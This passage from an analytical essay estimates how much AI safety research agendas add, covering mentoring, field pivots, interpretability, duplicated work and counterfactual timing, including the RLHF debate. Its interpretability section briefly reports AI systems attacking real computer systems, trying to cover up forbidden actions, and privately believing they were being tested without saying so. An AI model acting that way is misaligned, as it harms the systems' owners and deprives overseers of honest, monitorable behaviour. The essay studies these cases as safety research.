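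Mentors can also supervise more people in the same amount of time. MATS asks them to meet each fellow for at least an hour a week, and one mentor, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, has worked with about 60 fellows. In the Anthropic group, staff start the programme by presenting projects they have already thought out, and fellows have about a week to try some before choosing. A fellow who had to find a question alone could easily spend most of a ten-week programme doing so. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a pandemic modelling group in which a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher from the mentor's laboratory gives fellows extra feedback.

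A permanent employee needs much more supervision than an hour a week for one summer, so, as MATS found, organisations short of supervisors try to hire only people who need little supervision. Such people are hard to identify from an application. Across three groups of fellows, application materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings (MATS, 2026). A commercial coding test predicted who would be admitted but not how mentors would rate them. Employers rely instead on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. This is harder for a founder who does not yet know many people in the field.

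### Moving established scientists

Established scientists already know how to do research and can supervise their own students, so recruiting them would ease the shortage of mentors. But getting them to change subject is expensive.

The best evidence on how much money it takes to change what scientists study comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also sets aside money, usually $2 million to $3 million at a time, for research on a disease, population or method that it chooses. Funders had long assumed that scientists would adjust their research to such offers, according to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) tested this by estimating how scientists' decisions to apply depended on the money available and on how similar the requested research was to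 their earlier work. It found that scientists need a substantial amount of money to change direction even slightly.

According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls a move of that size a qualitatively small difference. At that price, moving thirty scientists would cost $30 million a year, not far short of what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. The cost per researcher is lower if the scientists bring people with them, at about $170,000 a year each for a professor who moves with five students.

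These figures may not apply to AI safety. Biomedical scientists can apply to the NIH for money to continue their existing work, so they have less reason to switch fields than researchers whose field is short of funds. Myers also found that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost, because the scientists who pursue them appear to be more productive. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project suggest that many researchers will at least consider alignment for much less than $1 million a year. But applicants haven't committed to doing the work, and some of them already worked on AI safety.

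Scientists who do move tend to produce less influential work at first. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares how far researchers moved from their previous work with the impact of their new work. It uses 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015, according to a press summary by Nature Asia. The further researchers moved, the harder their papers were to publish, the fewer citations the papers received, and the less likely they were to be among the most cited 5%. Patents showed a similar pattern.

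The same happened when scientists turned to COVID-19. Papers on the pandemic had more impact than usual because so many people wanted the information, but their impact still fell sharply as scientists moved further from their earlier work. An agenda on an urgent subject could therefore attract outsiders by offering them more attention than they would get in their own fields, even though their papers have less impact than specialists' papers.

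The penalty may be weaker evidence about ability than it appears. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer suggests that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences could explain some of it, and thinks the study neglects the benefits of changing field. Citations are also a poor guide to whether a paper makes a catastrophe less likely. A complexity theorist who solves one problem for UK AISI may get few citations and still remove an obstacle to the whole safety argument.

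Recruiting people before they have established careers does not avoid the problem. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who apply for a doctorate outside their previous discipline are less likely to get in. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage. Students who enrol after changing discipline are less likely to graduate, and no more likely than other students to produce exceptional work.

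An agenda can make it easier for researchers to join by keeping its problems close to their existing work. UK AISI does this by stating its problems as questions for particular disciplines, such as complexity theory or economics. Bergemann and Morris, for example, can work on AI using methods they already know. Writing these questions requires someone who understands both the safety argument and the other discipline well enough to translate between them. UK AISI admits that it has done this in more detail for some disciplines than for others. Much of the detail is in areas where its staff or collaborators already worked.

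## What the absorbed researchers add

An agenda that employs thirty people may add thirty researchers' worth of safety work or none. The amount depends on g, which is how much more someone achieves in a year of work on the agenda than they would have otherwise.

Suppose a year on the agenda is worth 0.6 for everyone who joins. A programmer who leaves an advertising firm adds 0.6. A researcher who leaves a safety project where she achieved 0.5 a year adds 0.1, and one who leaves a project where he achieved 1 a year has a g of −0.4. If ten recruits come from each of these three places, the average g is 0.1, and the thirty together add 3 researcher-years a year. If all thirty came from advertising, they would add 18.

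### Vacated posts and shared budgets

These figures assume that nobody fills the posts the recruits leave. Suppose the project that lost its best researcher finds a replacement who achieves 0.8 and who would otherwise have left the field. The project then loses only 0.2, and the g of the researcher who moved rises from −0.4 to 0.4. Far more people finish safety fellowships than find posts, so projects can probably replace junior staff easily. They would struggle to replace someone who can supervise others, so an agenda that takes a project's only mentor may do more damage than one that takes several of its juniors.

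Funding one researcher can also displace another's work. The programmer gives up no safety work when she leaves advertising, but if her salary comes from a fixed budget for safety research, that money would otherwise have paid for someone else's safety work. If the Alignment Project had funded her in place of one of the shortlisted proposals it turned down, her g would have been the difference between her work and the work in that proposal. An agenda avoids this loss only if it brings new money into safety research, for example by persuading professors whose universities already pay them to work on it.

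g can also exceed 1, if a recruit's old job was making the catastrophe more likely. In late 2026, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and then began to move more than 100 others. If their old work was bringing dangerous capabilities closer, stopping it is a benefit on top of whatever they achieve in their new posts. That benefit shrinks if Anthropic hires other people to do the old work, or if a rival soon does it instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

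### Selection for easy problems

An agenda may employ many people because its problems are easy, and easy problems may not be the important ones. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of AI safety now works on easy problems that are not the important ones.

He imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. Other people can easily see that Bob has results, but it is very hard to measure how much they help humanity survive.

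Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems. After a year, 80% of those on easy problems and 10% of those on hard ones have something to show a funder, and everyone else leaves. Of the 45 who remain, 40 work on easy problems. This split would be the same however important the easy problems were.

Wentworth accepts that easy problems could be the right ones. He assumes that most alignment research misses the likely bottlenecks, and links to other essays that argue for this. The selection model therefore explains how a field could fill up with unimportant work without anyone intending it, but does not show that this has happened in AI safety.

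He adds that many newcomers avoid the hard problems from the start. Another invented researcher, Carol, realises that an AI system that tampers with sensors can make its failures undetectable, so people cannot find and fix them by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies this, perhaps by saying that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem. More patient funders would have kept Alice working, but they would not have helped Carol because she never started.

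Employers may select agendas too. According to Wentworth, an AI company head who wants to win the race and also needs a safety strategy will adopt the view of risk that is easiest to reconcile with racing. If so, some agendas would offer many jobs because they suit the companies that pay for them.

If Wentworth is right, agendas with a high N tend to have a low g. An agenda that employs thirty people with a g of 0.05 adds 1.5 researcher-years a year, while one that employs three people with a g of 0.8 adds 2.4. A funder who chose between them by headcount would pick the one that adds less.

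However, how hard a problem is depends partly on who attempts it and how it is stated. Wentworth himself reports that physicists often see how to start on problems where typical science undergraduates have no idea, and he wants the field to recruit people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc. Debate, his example of an easy topic, includes the hard problem of tangled dishonest arguments, which UK AISI has turned into a question for complexity theorists. Restating a hard problem this way raises N without lowering g, but the restatement may leave out the hard part. Carol might simplify her problem by assuming that the sensors work, and someone writing an agenda can make the same mistake for the thirty people who follow it.

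### Training and tools

Work on unimportant problems may still prepare people for important ones. Around 2020 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, scored ten areas of AI research separately for how much contributions to them would help prevent an existential catastrophe and for how much people learn about such risks by working in them. He also scored how neglected each area was or would become. He calls the scores, all out of ten, entirely subjective. Five of the ten areas were:

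| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

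Critch's scores for helpfulness and educational value are almost uncorrelated across all ten areas (about 0.1). The scores are his guesses, but if they are roughly right, a low g for an agenda's results is weak evidence of what its researchers learn. He gives agent foundations his highest educational score because he thinks its researchers do the most to question the assumptions behind people's approach to existential safety.

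Training adds to g by making later work more productive. Suppose a recruit spends two years on an agenda whose results are worthless, but afterwards achieves 0.2 researcher-years more each year than she would have after two years elsewhere. Over the next ten years she adds 2 researcher-years, or 1 for each year on the agenda. If she has only two working years between leaving the agenda and the deadline, she adds 0.4, or 0.2 for each year on the agenda.

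Wentworth doubts that newcomers can learn to tackle the hard problems this way. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. Someone who spends a summer running experiments on an easy problem probably gets better mainly at running such experiments. That skill is useful if the important problems also need experiments, but much less useful if they need new theory.

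Modest results can also matter politically. Critch argues that a government can more easily require something of AI companies once researchers have shown that it is feasible. Companies can call a requirement impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years away, but that claim is harder to maintain once the methods exist. He values research on fairness and interpretability partly for this reason.

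The neglect scores indicate which areas companies would develop anyway. Critch expects little neglect of robustness because companies need it to sell AI products. A researcher who joins such an area may do competent work that somebody else would have done a few months later. A large number of jobs can be a sign that an area would develop anyway. For example, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work in some sense on adjusting models' behaviour by optimising their outputs, with funding from most of the industry.

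### Crowding and duplicated work

A field's size may slow its progress. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The papers came from ten large fields and appeared between 1960 and 2014, according to Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021). Chu and Evans reasoned that scientists with too much to read make sense of each new paper by relating it to well-known work, and that ideas arriving too fast keep each other from getting attention. They therefore predicted that large fields would keep citing the same established papers and that a new paper in them would be less likely to overturn existing ideas. Physics Today's *It's all too much* reports that they made six such predictions and found a significant correlation supporting each.

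Correlations cannot show that size is the cause. Chu and Evans concede in their supplement that the passage of time might explain both trends. A young field may try many approaches until it settles on a fruitful one, which then allows it to grow. It would end up large and settled without its size having slowed it down. The Physics Today writer also wondered whether averaging over a subject as broad as applied physics could produce spurious correlations.

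AI safety is also much smaller than these fields, so the study gives little reason to reduce g for an agenda of thirty people. If anything, it supports starting new agendas over adding people to a large established subject, where newcomers struggle to get noticed unless they build on the standard work. New subjects also tend to draw early-career researchers, who are less likely than established scientists to be leaving important projects. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, which analysed 1.5 million articles, finds that small teams of early-career researchers from varied backgrounds dominate a field's early stages.

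Duplication is a more direct loss. If two people on an agenda solve the same problem, the second may add nothing. Thompson and Kuhn identified patent applications filed at nearly the same time for the same invention, and found that 10 to 11% of patents were in such a race. If each race has two entrants, about one patent in twenty repeats another. Their method misses races in which one side gives up before filing. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews several studies and thinks 2 to 3% is a plausible rate for scientific discoveries. In one of the studies, 5.6% of new keywords appeared in more than one paper in the year they were introduced, but some of those papers had the same author.

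Duplication also leaves other problems untouched. In Gabrovski (2017), *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth*, firms choose among a limited number of projects without coordinating, so several pick the same one while other worthwhile projects go undone. The effect can be large when there are few problems. If thirty researchers each choose at random from thirty equally good problems, the chance that nobody chooses a given problem is (29/30)³⁰, or about 36%. On average, about eleven problems have nobody working on them, and about eleven researchers are redundant. With a hundred problems, only about four researchers would be redundant.

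Researchers can avoid most of this duplication if they know what others are doing. The American Inventors Protection Act made it the default to publish patent applications 18 months after filing. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* measured duplication by how often existing patents blocked later applications, and found that the law reduced it in both the American and European patent systems. Someone who writes a research agenda can do something similar with little effort by keeping a public list of who is working on which problem. Some repetition is worth keeping, since a safety method is more trustworthy when two teams have tested it independently. A loss of around 5% would matter much less than whether the recruits came from advertising or from a better safety project.

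### Interpretability

Interpretability has employed more people than almost any other agenda in AI safety, so it is a good test of these arguments. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers worked on reverse-engineering the algorithms inside networks in 2025, and 50 to 100 on sparse coding, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into separate concepts. It estimated between one and ten for most theoretical agendas. The figures are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the interpretability figures can't be added together because the entries overlap too much.

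Mechanistic interpretability grew on early successes with simplified models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers had looked without success for single neurons that each stood for one concept, such as "cat". In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, including one that seemed to represent God in a model with only 512 neurons. Tens of millions of dollars in funding followed. By 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on simplified models were failing on real ones. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and the "God" combination sometimes responded to text unrelated to religion. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

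This fits Wentworth's model fairly well. Simplified models gave people results to publish, but those results were a poor guide to the systems that matter. Two of the largest teams have since changed course. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to trying to solve safety problems directly. Anthropic's team had long aimed to completely understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

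The team changed priorities partly because fully explaining a model has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text looks easier. But much of Lindsey's argument is about new demand for the team's skills. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may catch less by reading what it writes. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. This new demand could lead a team to change priorities even if its old agenda were going well.

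Some of the work on the old agenda is still useful. Google DeepMind reports that its researchers' skills and tools transfer well to important problems outside traditional interpretability. A tool from Anthropic is a good example. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a further model to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training favours informative descriptions, because leaving out too much makes the reconstruction worse. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported the findings.

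The tool does not need a map of the network's mechanisms, so it is weak evidence for the value of reverse engineering itself. It is better evidence that reverse engineering trains researchers, because its authors include Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who had both led earlier work on tracing mechanisms inside models. It is unclear how much credit the old agenda deserves. If the same people had begun with practical monitoring, they might have built such a tool sooner, or they might have lacked the experience to think of it. g depends on which would have happened, and no similar team began with monitoring.

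The two teams' decisions also do not show that full explanation is impossible. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack many concepts into each neuron. In preliminary audits of one language model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles", the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers this an important update but sees no sign that interpretability will soon be solved. If Cammarata is right, many researchers spent years working around an obstacle that was smaller than they believed. When many people work on one agenda, they can all adopt its author's mistaken assumptions.

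### Research that adds to the risk

Absorbed researchers can also make a catastrophe more likely. Critch rates research on training several AI agents together as low in helpfulness because he expects companies to use the results mainly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. Research on getting AI agents to cooperate could prevent destructive conflicts between them, but it might help them collude and exclude people. He thinks agent foundations research could also be misused, since a very good theory of human decisions might help advertisers control public opinion. He suggests applying the theory to areas such as interpretability and fairness rather than keeping it secret, because fundamental theory is hard to communicate even when people try. He is less sure about uses that speed up AI in general.

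Small accelerations can be harmful because they take working time away from everyone in the field. If an agenda's side effects bring the deadline forward by one week, a field of 1,100 people loses about 21 researcher-years. Thirty people working for four years with a g of 0.5 add 60 researcher-years, so an acceleration of just under three weeks would cancel their contribution. It would be very hard to tell whether one agenda had caused a change of that size.

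Some researchers look for methods that make AI systems both safer and more capable. Arb Research lists one such agenda, pursued by about 15 people at the company AE Studio. Companies have a commercial reason to adopt such a method, so it may reach more systems than one that makes products worse. But the companies would probably have developed many of these methods themselves, and in those cases the researchers add little safety and may still bring the deadline forward.

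## The chance that others would create the agenda anyway

An author can add value by writing an agenda that somebody else would have written later, because researchers can start work on it sooner. Suppose an equivalent agenda was certain to appear four years after hers, and thirty researchers work on hers in the meantime. The earlier start adds 120 researcher-years, if each of them adds a full researcher-year annually. Multiplying the agenda's value by the chance that nobody else would have created it gives zero, which leaves out this gain.

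Others might also have created a worse agenda or drawn different people to it. Usually, though, the main gain is advancement, which is how much earlier the agenda exists than it otherwise would have. T measures this.

### Calculating the advancement

Suppose that others would create the agenda at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that they still have not done so after t years is e^(−λt). If our researcher's agenda is ready after a years, it makes a difference at time t only if t is later than a and nobody else has created it by then. Adding up that chance over all times after a gives

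T = ∫ e^(−λt) dt, from t = a to infinity, = e^(−λa) / λ

Here e^(−λa) is the chance that she finishes first, and 1/λ is her average lead if she does, meaning how much longer the others would have taken. If she needs two years and λ is 0.2, she has a 67% chance of finishing first and an average lead of five years if she does, so T is about 3.4 years. If λ is 0.05, the chance is 90% and the average lead is 20 years, so T is about 18 years.

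Suppose that λ = 0.2 and that research stops mattering 20 years from now. Thirty people working on her agenda from year 2 to year 20 would do 540 researcher-years of work. The expected advancement before the cut-off is just under 3.3 years, so the correct figure for her contribution is about 98 researcher-years. Multiplying the 540 by a probability gives a different result. The chance that nobody else would create the agenda in those 20 years is about 2%, which gives 10 researcher-years, and the chance that nobody else finishes before she does is 67%, which gives 362.

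Nobody knows λ exactly, and using a best guess for it underestimates the average T. If λ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.05, the average T is 10.7 years, but using the average rate of 0.125 gives only 6.2. A long period of neglect also suggests that λ is low. If people could have written the agenda at any time in the past ten years and nobody did, the odds shift from even to more than four to one in favour of the lower rate. However, people may have left the problem alone because they saw no way to make progress, in which case s is low too.

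### When the rate changes or others react

*busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post on why mathematicians so often prove the same theorem at once, points out that the standard model of random arrivals has a constant rate, which means that the work gets no easier with time. This assumption is often wrong for agendas, because a problem becomes more obvious once it starts to cause trouble. Suppose λ is 0.05 for the next five years and 0.5 afterwards, when the problem begins to appear in commercial products. T is then about four years, compared with 18 if the rate had stayed at 0.05. Someone who looks only at how few people work on a problem today can easily miss this increase and overestimate T.

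The formula also assumes that other people ignore what she is doing. If she announces that she is writing the agenda, they may leave it to her. Take λ = 0.2 again, and suppose that she has a one in five chance of success and that her rivals all stop for the two years she needs. On average, the agenda arrives three years early if she succeeds and two years late if she fails, so the expected result is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1, a delay of one year. If the rivals had carried on, she would have advanced the agenda by about 0.7 years in expectation. She can reduce this danger by publishing drafts and saying clearly when she has given up. A good draft may also prompt someone else to finish the agenda, so that a failed attempt still brings it forward.

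Rivals who have nearly finished their own work are harder to discourage. Clancy cites Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's study of structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins. Most of those beaten to publication still published, and they received only about 20% fewer citations than the winners. Clancy suspects that scientists who start after a rival has published do much worse.

If the rival agenda would have been worse, hers continues to add value after the rival would have appeared. Suppose the rival would have come three years later, made each researcher half as productive, and been used for ten years. The better agenda is then worth five years of full-quality work in addition to the three gained by starting earlier. But if the rival would have been 20% better over those ten years and hers keeps it from catching on, she loses two of the three years she gained.

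Some of these differences may never disappear. The first widely used agenda fixes a subject's vocabulary, its standard tests and what its students learn, and latecomers have good reason to build on all of that. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) gives a mild example from computer science. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing answered the same kind of question in 1936 using different formal systems, and the paper suggests that science would have advanced if Church's framework had dominated. That is some reason to think a field would exist without a particular founder, but it is little evidence about whether the founder's choices matter. In a field with a deadline, a bad standard test could misdirect most of the work done before the deadline.

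If someone else had created the agenda, it might also have employed different people, which would change g more than T. A company would probably have staffed it with its own engineers and paid them from its own revenue, whereas a charity-funded version may hire people away from other safety projects.

### Simultaneous discovery

Estimating λ is harder than using it. The best evidence comes from cases in which several people made the same discovery independently.

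In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 cases by 1961. According to John Hedley Brooke in the London Review of Books, Merton thought that independent simultaneous discoveries were the rule and that single discoveries needed explaining. In most single discoveries, he argued, other researchers were close but stopped because somebody had beaten them. He pointed to how much scientists worry about being first, which would make little sense if nobody else was close.

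A list of examples cannot give a rate, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter tried to avoid this problem by examining about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970, whether or not they had several inventors. He found more than one plausible effort for 105 of them (about 55%), and more than one success or near-success for 72 (about 38%). These shares are high, but well below Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more independent teams invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time.

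Potter's categories are also useful for agendas. He counts Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for something like a transistor as an earlier description, although almost certainly nobody could have built a working one with the materials of the time, and Bell Labs did not file its own patent until 1948. Similarly, a blog post that names a danger shows that the idea was available, but it should not count as a rival agenda, because a newcomer may still be unable to do anything with it.

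His figures do not give λ directly, because he set no limit on the time between one inventor and the next. λ is about 0.1 if the 72 cases are all those in which a second inventor would have succeeded within five years, and about 0.02 if the window is 20 years.

Studies of ordinary papers give lower rates. In a survey of 1,947 academics in 1966, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten during a whole project was about 2.5%. Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of protein structures had more than one independent discoverer. They could count almost every attempt because structural biologists deposit their models in a shared database before publication.

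Clancy uses such figures to estimate how long the world would wait for a discovery that its author had abandoned. If someone else has a 2 to 3% chance of making the discovery each year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody makes it within 20 years. If the same 2 to 3% covers a two-year project, that chance rises to 74 to 82%. Patents could imply even longer waits. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office issued only 1,329 decisions in disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the number of patents granted from applications in a comparable period.

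These averages conceal a large difference between important and unimportant ideas. The group of similar proteins that attracted the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the median group, and biologists crowded into proteins whose features predicted many citations. Clancy therefore suggests that the yearly chance for a visibly important discovery might be 10% instead of 2 or 3%. With two years of preparation, T varies as follows:

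| Chance each year that others create the agenda | Chance that nobody does within 20 years | T |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 60% | 38 years |
| 10% | 12% | 7.7 years |
| 20% | 1% | 2.9 years |
| 40% | Almost none | 0.7 years |

A deadline will usually cut the 38 years short, but the lower rows show how quickly the gain shrinks when a subject is popular.

Two citation studies from 2025 also find that major discoveries often come in groups. Li and colleagues studied 12,564 influential papers that had largely replaced their most-cited predecessor, and treated papers that replaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. Most predecessors had few successors, but a few had many. Merton's model does not predict this pattern if λ is the same for every problem, which suggests that λ varies greatly. However, two papers can replace the same predecessor without reporting the same discovery, so the method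 probably counts some that are not real duplicates.

The disruptiveness index that Li and colleagues used also misses some disruptive papers. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the index can fall from its maximum to its minimum when one of two papers reporting the same breakthrough cites the other. Among Nobel-winning and other landmark papers, the ten for which the index differed most from the study's own measure all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs. However, the study's definition of a simultaneous breakthrough includes a single team splitting its result between two papers, which provides no evidence about rivals.

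Separated scientific communities offer a more direct test, because each shows what happens without the other's discoveries. The First World War cut off most contact between scientists on opposing sides, and the titles of their papers grew less alike every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. But Clancy notes that the total number of American mathematics papers and their citations did not change much once Soviet work became available. Perhaps the most important ideas had already crossed the border, or Americans had found them independently.

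Clancy thinks the discoveries most at risk of being lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people try to make them. Potter is less worried because his list includes such inventions and the overall rate is still high, but he did not analyze them separately. If Clancy is right, an author should look for problems she has unusual reasons to think important. Where everyone agrees that an agenda is needed, she should assume several people are already writing it.

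All this evidence concerns discoveries and inventions, which differ from research agendas. Nobody can patent a list of research problems, and writing the list earns less academic credit than solving a problem on it, so fewer people may compete to write one. But an agenda takes less work than most inventions, and two agendas can serve the same purpose without sharing any problems, so someone else may be more likely to write an adequate substitute. It is unclear which effect is larger.

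### Academics and companies

How many other people might write the agenda depends on who has a reason to write it. In AI safety, most of these people are outside the field.

Academic AI research is so large that even a small overlap with safety matters. Suppose 90,000 academics work on AI, 1% of their work happens to help keep very capable systems under control, and we discount that work by 80% relative to work aimed directly at the problem. They would contribute the equivalent of 180 researcher-years a year, against about 600 from technical AI safety by a 2025 count. They would contribute only 18 with a discount of 98%, and 810 with a discount of 10%. People who think that alignment needs focused attention will choose a discount close to 98%, because researchers with other goals may never work on the hardest problems.

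Even if academics contribute little now, they may well create such agendas in future. As AI systems become more capable, their failures give researchers more to study and universities more reason to hire people who study them. For example, a hospital that cannot trust a model on unusual scans will welcome research on robustness, whatever its staff think about catastrophes. The overlap between academic research and the work needed to prevent catastrophes also varies between problems. If making AI safe requires solving both robustness and deception, an agenda on deception is still needed even when many academics work on robustness.

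Companies have more specific incentives. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted the 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They then asked whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The main results were:

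| Area | Share of the 80 papers | Companies' incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 39% | Strong for methods that already work, since they make products more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 24% | Indirect, through understanding models and attracting technical staff |
| Robustness | 13% | Strong, since customers want reliable systems |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Strong, but companies may prefer tests that are easy to pass |
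| Safety by design | 3% | Unlikely to grow much |
| Deliberately creating examples of misaligned models | 1% | Unlikely to grow much |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0% | Unlikely to grow much |

A new agenda in one of the bottom three areas should have a lower λ than one on robustness. Delaney and colleagues conclude that those areas may progress slowly without support from governments, charities or academics. One grant described earlier fits this conclusion. The UK government's Alignment Project funded work on Scientist AI, an attempt to build a system that is safe by design.

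Competition can also vary within a broad area, however. Delaney and colleagues expect companies working on human feedback to concentrate on methods that pay off quickly and to neglect speculative ones such as debate. An author could therefore find little competition for a debate agenda, even though human feedback is the most popular area. Critch, whose scores for neglect appeared earlier, expected that by 2030 companies would take up research on training several AI agents together. This is consistent with the zero for interacting systems, because Google DeepMind has published papers on how AI agents interact, but Delaney and colleagues found none specifically about how they can do so safely.

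The count leaves out unpublished research, which is probably common in robustness because a published defence can help attackers. It also doesn't measure what company leaders care about. Anthropic produced 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suspect that its history and values explain this better than general commercial incentives do. So a weak business case is only moderate evidence that companies won't work on a problem.

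Safety evaluations are an example of an agenda that others would create in a worse form. Companies want to show regulators and customers that their models are safe, so they will write tests. But a test that is too easy gives false reassurance, and paid outside testers also have a reason to please the company. An independent agenda could therefore be valuable even if T is close to zero.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

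Researchers have argued in unusual detail about what would have happened without the safety work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate an AI system's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, hoping it would lead to more ambitious safety methods. RLHF later became a standard way to make chatbots helpful, and some people in AI safety came to see the work as a mistake that sped up the AI industry.

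Christiano defended work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He believes that somebody was definitely going to develop RLHF eventually. He argues that doing it early was still useful because researchers could start on the next problem sooner, and because people might otherwise have settled on a cruder method.

He also describes a rate that changed over time. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, and so did many alignment researchers. As language models improved, companies had ever stronger reasons to try it. This resembles the example above in which λ jumps from 0.05 to 0.5 and T is about four years.

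A commenter named Oliver disagreed that RLHF was bound to arrive soon. He argued that a long time had passed between OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other company focused on capabilities had set up RLHF in the meantime. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Oliver was not persuaded, since Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. He wanted examples of teams at other organisations that Christiano had not influenced.

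That is the right kind of evidence to ask for, but a few years without a rival are only weak evidence that nobody else would have created the agenda. If λ had been 0.2 throughout, there would still have been a 37% chance of no independent effort in five years. OpenAI had also published its method in 2017, so anyone interested could copy it instead of inventing it.

They also disagreed about the alternatives. Christiano thought that training on good examples of dialogue would have had a very similar effect to ChatGPT's RLHF. Soon afterwards Microsoft released Sydney, a chatbot that behaved erratically. Oliver thought it came from the next-best method and was commercially unviable. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney is weak evidence for either side, because nobody in the exchange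 knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it.

By the end, both sides measured the harm in time. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, and Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks. At the field's 2025 size, these estimates amount to between 21 and 340 researcher-years of lost preparation. Not all of that loss is due to RLHF, though Oliver attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it.

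If RLHF would have come a few years later anyway, the researchers who developed it deserve less credit for its benefits as well as less blame for its harms. A researcher who excuses the harm by saying that others would have done the work cannot also claim the full benefit. Oliver made roughly this complaint, recalling that people who worked on RLHF had also argued that it might well not have happened without them.

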